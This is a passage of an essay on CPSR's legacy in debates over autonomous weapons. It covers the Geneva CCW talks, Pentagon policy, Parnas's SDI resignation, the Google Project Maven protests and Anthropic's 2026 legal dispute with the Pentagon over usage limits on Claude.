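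This is a good reply to anyone who compares machines with an ideal soldier. But the governor can only apply the law to the situation as the robot has classified it, so it is subject to the gap between model and world that Smith described. If the robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the governor may approve the attack. The dispute therefore depends on whether machines can classify people better than soldiers do, in real wars and against enemies who are trying to fool them. Machines' mistakes may also be more alike than soldiers' mistakes. One frightened soldier may fire at the wrong car, but a thousand drones with the same software might all make the same error on the same day, much as the radar would have lost any four aircraft that used the trick.

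AI progress has weakened CPSR's side of this dispute. No one would now say that the best AI systems have less common sense than a small child. A current language model gives sensible advice about a fallen tree on the way to a friend's house, although nobody wrote a rule about fallen trees for it. The critics were right that programmers could not write down common sense, but they did not foresee that a machine could learn much of it from huge amounts of text. They also cited automatic translation as a promise that AI researchers had failed to keep. But in November 2026 the Italian magazine *Internazionale* published a Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026), with a machine translation beneath the English so that Italians could read it immediately.

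The arguments about speed have held up better. Two very capable machines facing each other would still leave people little time to intervene, probably less than two stupid ones would. Intelligence also can't make up for missing evidence. If a radar return could be either a missile or something harmless, and the other instruments provide no further evidence, even a cleverer machine has to guess. Progress may help somewhat here too. In June 1980 people took minutes to find the error by comparing instruments, and a machine could do it in seconds. That is a reason to use AI to check warnings, but it doesn't follow that AI should act on them.

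### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Their draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This definition was provisional, because the experts had agreed that no part of the text was final until they had agreed on all of it. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

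The convention's review conference in November was supposed to turn this work into negotiations. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, as Farge reported, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft's wording changed over the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but his account is detailed. By Friday night the majority had given up its demand for a definite treaty. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned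 prohibitions and restrictions.

States therefore have until 2028 to work out something that may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. Activists said that armed drones that can strike on their own were already in use in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely.

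Some observers now want to negotiate elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s. That would avoid the veto, but Russia and the United States could decline to join, and an agreement without them would do little to stop the race that Suchman described.

### American policy

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a Department of Defense summary. It does not require a person to approve every attack. The directive also requires a weapon to have performed well "under realistic conditions". David Parnas would have approved of that requirement, though an enemy can change which conditions are realistic by adopting a new tactic.

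On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking how he would limit the risks if a revision reduced testing, sped weapons into service or left less room for human judgment. Senators of both parties wanted firmer rules. That month the Senate's draft defence bill would have forbidden the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, the possibility CPSR originally feared. The bill would also have required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out that it did not explain what that meant. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

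On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. He named the project to create it after Agincourt, where English archers beat a larger French army in 1415. DARPA's planners had also hoped to beat larger forces with better technology, but Hegseth emphasises large numbers of cheap drones. Humans may pilot many of these remotely, since the command's mission statement refers to "unmanned" systems, which need not choose their own targets.

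Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants the command to start operating by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if the legislation doesn't pass.

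## Do employee protests against military AI contracts continue CPSR's work?

The Pentagon can have autonomous weapons only if people build them. CPSR's members thought that people who built computer systems had a duty to the public, because they knew better than most what computers could not do, and that they had to explain those limits even when it hurt their own field. The military paid for much of American computer science, so a member who said that a missile defence would never work was arguing against grants that might have gone to friends. Finn and DuPont think this willingness to lose money and work gave CPSR much of its credibility.

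### Wrong, or only unworkable?

CPSR was modelled on Physicians for Social Responsibility, which dated from the 1960s and had an easier task. A doctor who describes what a nuclear bomb does to a city hardly needs a moral argument, because everyone already wants to avoid those injuries. But when a programmer says that a missile defence will fail, that leaves open whether a working one would be a good idea.

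In August 1982 several CPSR members exchanged messages about what made the physicians effective and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends. Members also argued that year over whether to say that military computing was wrong or only that it would not work. Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, especially about the limits of computing.

CPSR did some of both. Suchman and her co-director John Larson wrote in its first newsletter that local meetings were a place to discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare". In public, members would comment specifically on the role of computers in nuclear weapons.

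Technical arguments let people with different politics work together, brought in allies such as Parnas, and gave members a standing that other opponents of the arms race lacked. But officials could always answer that better technology was coming. Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that Commander James Offutt of the SDI office conceded that current programming methods would probably not be reliable enough. Offutt added that SDI was a research programme whose purpose was to find better methods.

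A moral objection would have held even if software improved, but opponents could have dismissed it as politics. The 1984 article on Strategic Computing combined moral and technical objections by opposing reliance on AI specifically for decisions in situations of "potentially devastating consequence". How reliable a machine needs to be depends on how much harm it can do, so setting that standard is partly a moral judgment. This kind of objection should last longer against computers that control nuclear missiles than against most other machines.

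### Parnas on professional responsibility

Parnas was earning $1,000 a day on the SDI panel when he resigned. He was the first scientist hired by the SDI office who was known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. In his resignation letter, he wrote that scientists and engineers had a duty to tell Reagan "we have no technological magic" that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and that the public should know this too.

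Parnas later set out his reasons in an essay, *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988). *Obligations*, a Stanford University teaching page, summarizes his guidelines in three points: professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore ethics, and must make sure they are solving a real problem and not just pleasing their superiors.

Parnas thought many of his colleagues were failing on the last point. In a *Peace Magazine* interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he described scientists who knew that the SDI of Reagan's speeches wasn't real and told him, "but it is good for my laboratory". The officers in charge saw their job as getting more money for SDI, and left some higher authority to decide what was best for peace.

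He thought engineers could do some military work. He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, because they inevitably harm innocent people. But he could imagine helping to build more precise weapons, preferably for an international police force, and he agreed with Einstein that refusing to work on weapons may sometimes "put the world in the hands of its worst enemies". The duty he described was mainly to be honest, and an engineer could meet it by building a weapon that worked and had a good purpose.

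These rules are less helpful when experts disagree. Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was not convinced either that SDI was feasible or that it was infeasible. If he meant that, he could follow all three rules and still continue the research. Parnas's example does support having the disagreement in public, where people who don't depend on the funding can judge it.

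Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts immediately after speaking out, and was surprised when he did not. By 1987, however, he no longer wanted any from the United States. CPSR gave him its Norbert Wiener Award that year.

### A narrower duty and an older group

Other computer scientists took a narrower view of responsibility. Since the Vietnam War, some in the field had been pressing bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery to speak out against military uses of computing and Pentagon-funded research. *The Boundaries of Responsibility* (Kennedy, 2025) says that a public statement by computer scientists in 1984 rejected those calls. Two official studies had recently warned that society was becoming vulnerable to computer breakdowns. The scientists wanted to restore confidence in computers and commit the profession to the wellbeing of the people its systems affected.

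A large professional society can agree more easily on reliability than on war, since some of its members work for the military. But reliability was also CPSR's subject. If nobody can make a weapon dependable, even an engineer whose duty extends only to reliability ought to say so.

Computer People for Peace, a network of anti-war activists in the computer industry, took the broader view before CPSR did. It began in New York in 1968 or 1969, had about 200 members and had disbanded by 1974, according to The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us*. Its members held CPSR's idea of duty ten years earlier and applied it to privacy. In 1972 they told Congress that they did not know how to design databanks with the protections people needed, and that they could not let the public believe otherwise.

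The earlier group had much wider aims. It campaigned against "corporate racism" and helped raise $100,000 in bail for a jailed Black Panther, whom the judge then refused to release. Finn and DuPont count the group as an early influence on some people in CPSR. CPSR was more cautious. Its members could hold any politics they liked and rarely discussed party politics.

### Project Maven

The best-known recent protest began at Google in 2018. The Pentagon had far more surveillance drone video than its analysts could watch, and it wanted AI to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage under Project Maven. According to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, Google supplied technical help and machine-learning software that was free for anyone to use.

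Google employees discovered that technology they had worked on would be used in a Pentagon AI project. About 3,000 of them signed an open letter, published on 4 April (Global News, *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*). "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote.

This is a moral objection, of the kind Smith had wanted CPSR to avoid in public. A purely technical objection would have been hard to make, since Google was good at finding objects in pictures. Suchman gave a second reason in her interview with Hendrix, saying that the employees had no confidence that anyone could use the technology for this purpose legally and ethically. Better software would not remove that doubt, because it concerns the whole use of the system, including the people who choose the targets.

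About a dozen employees resigned. At the start of June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. On 7 June it published AI principles, promising not to design AI for weapons but saying it would keep working with the military in other areas. In a comment reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*, Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School in New York, said that how Google acted on the principles would matter more than the statement.

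Asaro had drafted a letter from academics supporting the employees, with Suchman and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, as co-authors, according to The New School's *Media Studies’ Peter Asaro Urges Google to Withdraw from Controversial Pentagon Contract*. The three asked Google to end its work on Maven and to promise not to develop military technologies or let the military use its customers' personal data. The Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* records that they also asked Google to support a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 90 academics had signed when the letter came out in May, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. By 25 June it had 1,179 signatures. ICRAC, which hosted the letter, put Suchman's name first.

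The letter is directly linked to CPSR, because a CPSR founder helped write it. But she did so to support people who had organised themselves more than a month earlier. The letter is therefore good evidence that CPSR's ideas reached the protest's allies, but much weaker evidence that they inspired the protest.

### Speaking out and withholding work

CPSR's members presented their activism as a moral choice rather than labour action. Finn and DuPont think this helped them avoid retaliation, which was a realistic fear because Silicon Valley firms were firing people who tried to organise unions in the chip factories. Most of CPSR's members were also not building the weapons they criticised, so they had no work on them to withhold. A Boston group, High Technology Professionals for Peace, came closer to labour action by finding people jobs outside the defence industry.

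CPSR argued against SDI for years without stopping it, while Google's employees got most of what they wanted in about two months. They worked for the company that held the contract, and the company needed them, so they didn't have to convince Congress or the public.

But Google could also dismiss employees who protested. In April 2024 some held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people and continued the contract. It said they had disrupted work, while the organisers said some had taken no part. The dismissals show how much such protests depend on the employer's tolerance. The 2018 protesters had signed a letter and, in some cases, resigned, but these employees occupied offices, so the dismissals don't prove that Google would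 now punish people for signing a letter.

Google also dropped its promise on weapons, removing it from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Meanwhile, Maven had continued without Google, and the data company Palantir had become its leading contractor.

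Suchman still thought in 2021 that the protest had done lasting good. She said it had shaken people at the Pentagon and led to a wave of ethical guidelines, including some for the military. That may be right, but guidelines are easy to revise, as Google showed. A limit written into a contract is harder to change because both sides have to agree.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 such a limit led to a much larger dispute, and this time the company itself refused. The American military had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in its operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

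Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from a later judgment. In January Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

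Like CPSR, Amodei argued partly from reliability when he publicly explained the refusal. He said that current AI was not dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be needed for defence. This objection will no longer apply if the models improve enough. He opposed mass surveillance for a different reason, because he thought it incompatible with democratic values, and AI makes it more dangerous by doing it well.

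At a hearing in May, two of the judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, turned the point about reliability against Anthropic. They suggested that AI's unpredictability helped to justify the government's distrust of the supplier. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. CPSR had used much the same premise to argue that the military should not rely on such machines. But the Pentagon had wanted fewer restrictions on using Anthropic's AI, so unpredictability does little to explain their dispute.

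Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. It won one case on 27 August, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set the designation aside and called the evidence for it "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. The full court had reversed earlier rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

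On 13 March a group of employees from Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This was closer to CPSR's way of working than the Maven letter had been, because they were speaking as individuals with relevant knowledge about a contract their own employers did not hold. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had once rescued CPSR, joined another brief with several free-speech groups. The Clearinghouse also lists a Marc Rotenberg of Washington among the people in the case. CPSR's former Washington director has the same name, but the name and city are not enough to establish that he is the same person.

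The ruling could make other contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That would be a loss by CPSR's standards even if the Pentagon was right about Claude, because contractors are often the only people outside government who know how well a system works.

### The case for working with the military

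Many people think companies and their employees should leave these decisions to elected governments. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier of essential AI that sells to the military and then "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", which he argued would leave officers unsure what they could do with it.

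A commander in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder whether a supplier will object, but the Pentagon could have avoided that uncertainty by buying from someone else. According to the California court, the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Nor does limiting the military to "lawful" uses rule out autonomous weapons, because American law does not ban them and Congress is still debating the rules.

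CPSR's approach is easier to defend against the charge of overriding voters. When Parnas told the public that SDI would not work, he gave people information and left the decision to them and their representatives. Employees who withhold their work go further than informing the public, and nobody elected them. Still, a free country doesn't normally force civilians to build weapons, and people who refuse are making a decision about their own work.

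The other common argument is that refusal leaves the work to less careful firms. Maven continued after Google withdrew, but without some of the people most worried about its use. Someone who stays can argue for better tests or stricter limits, but may also get used to the work, as Parnas thought his colleagues had.

The argument that refusal overrules the voters and the argument that a less careful firm will take the work are hard to press fully in the same case. If another firm can easily take over, the government still gets its system, so the refusal has not overruled the voters. If no other firm can, refusal may deprive an elected government of something it needs, but the work doesn't pass to anyone less careful. Maven was closer to the first situation. A company with a much better model than its rivals would be closer to the second, and its employees would have more power than CPSR's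 members ever had.
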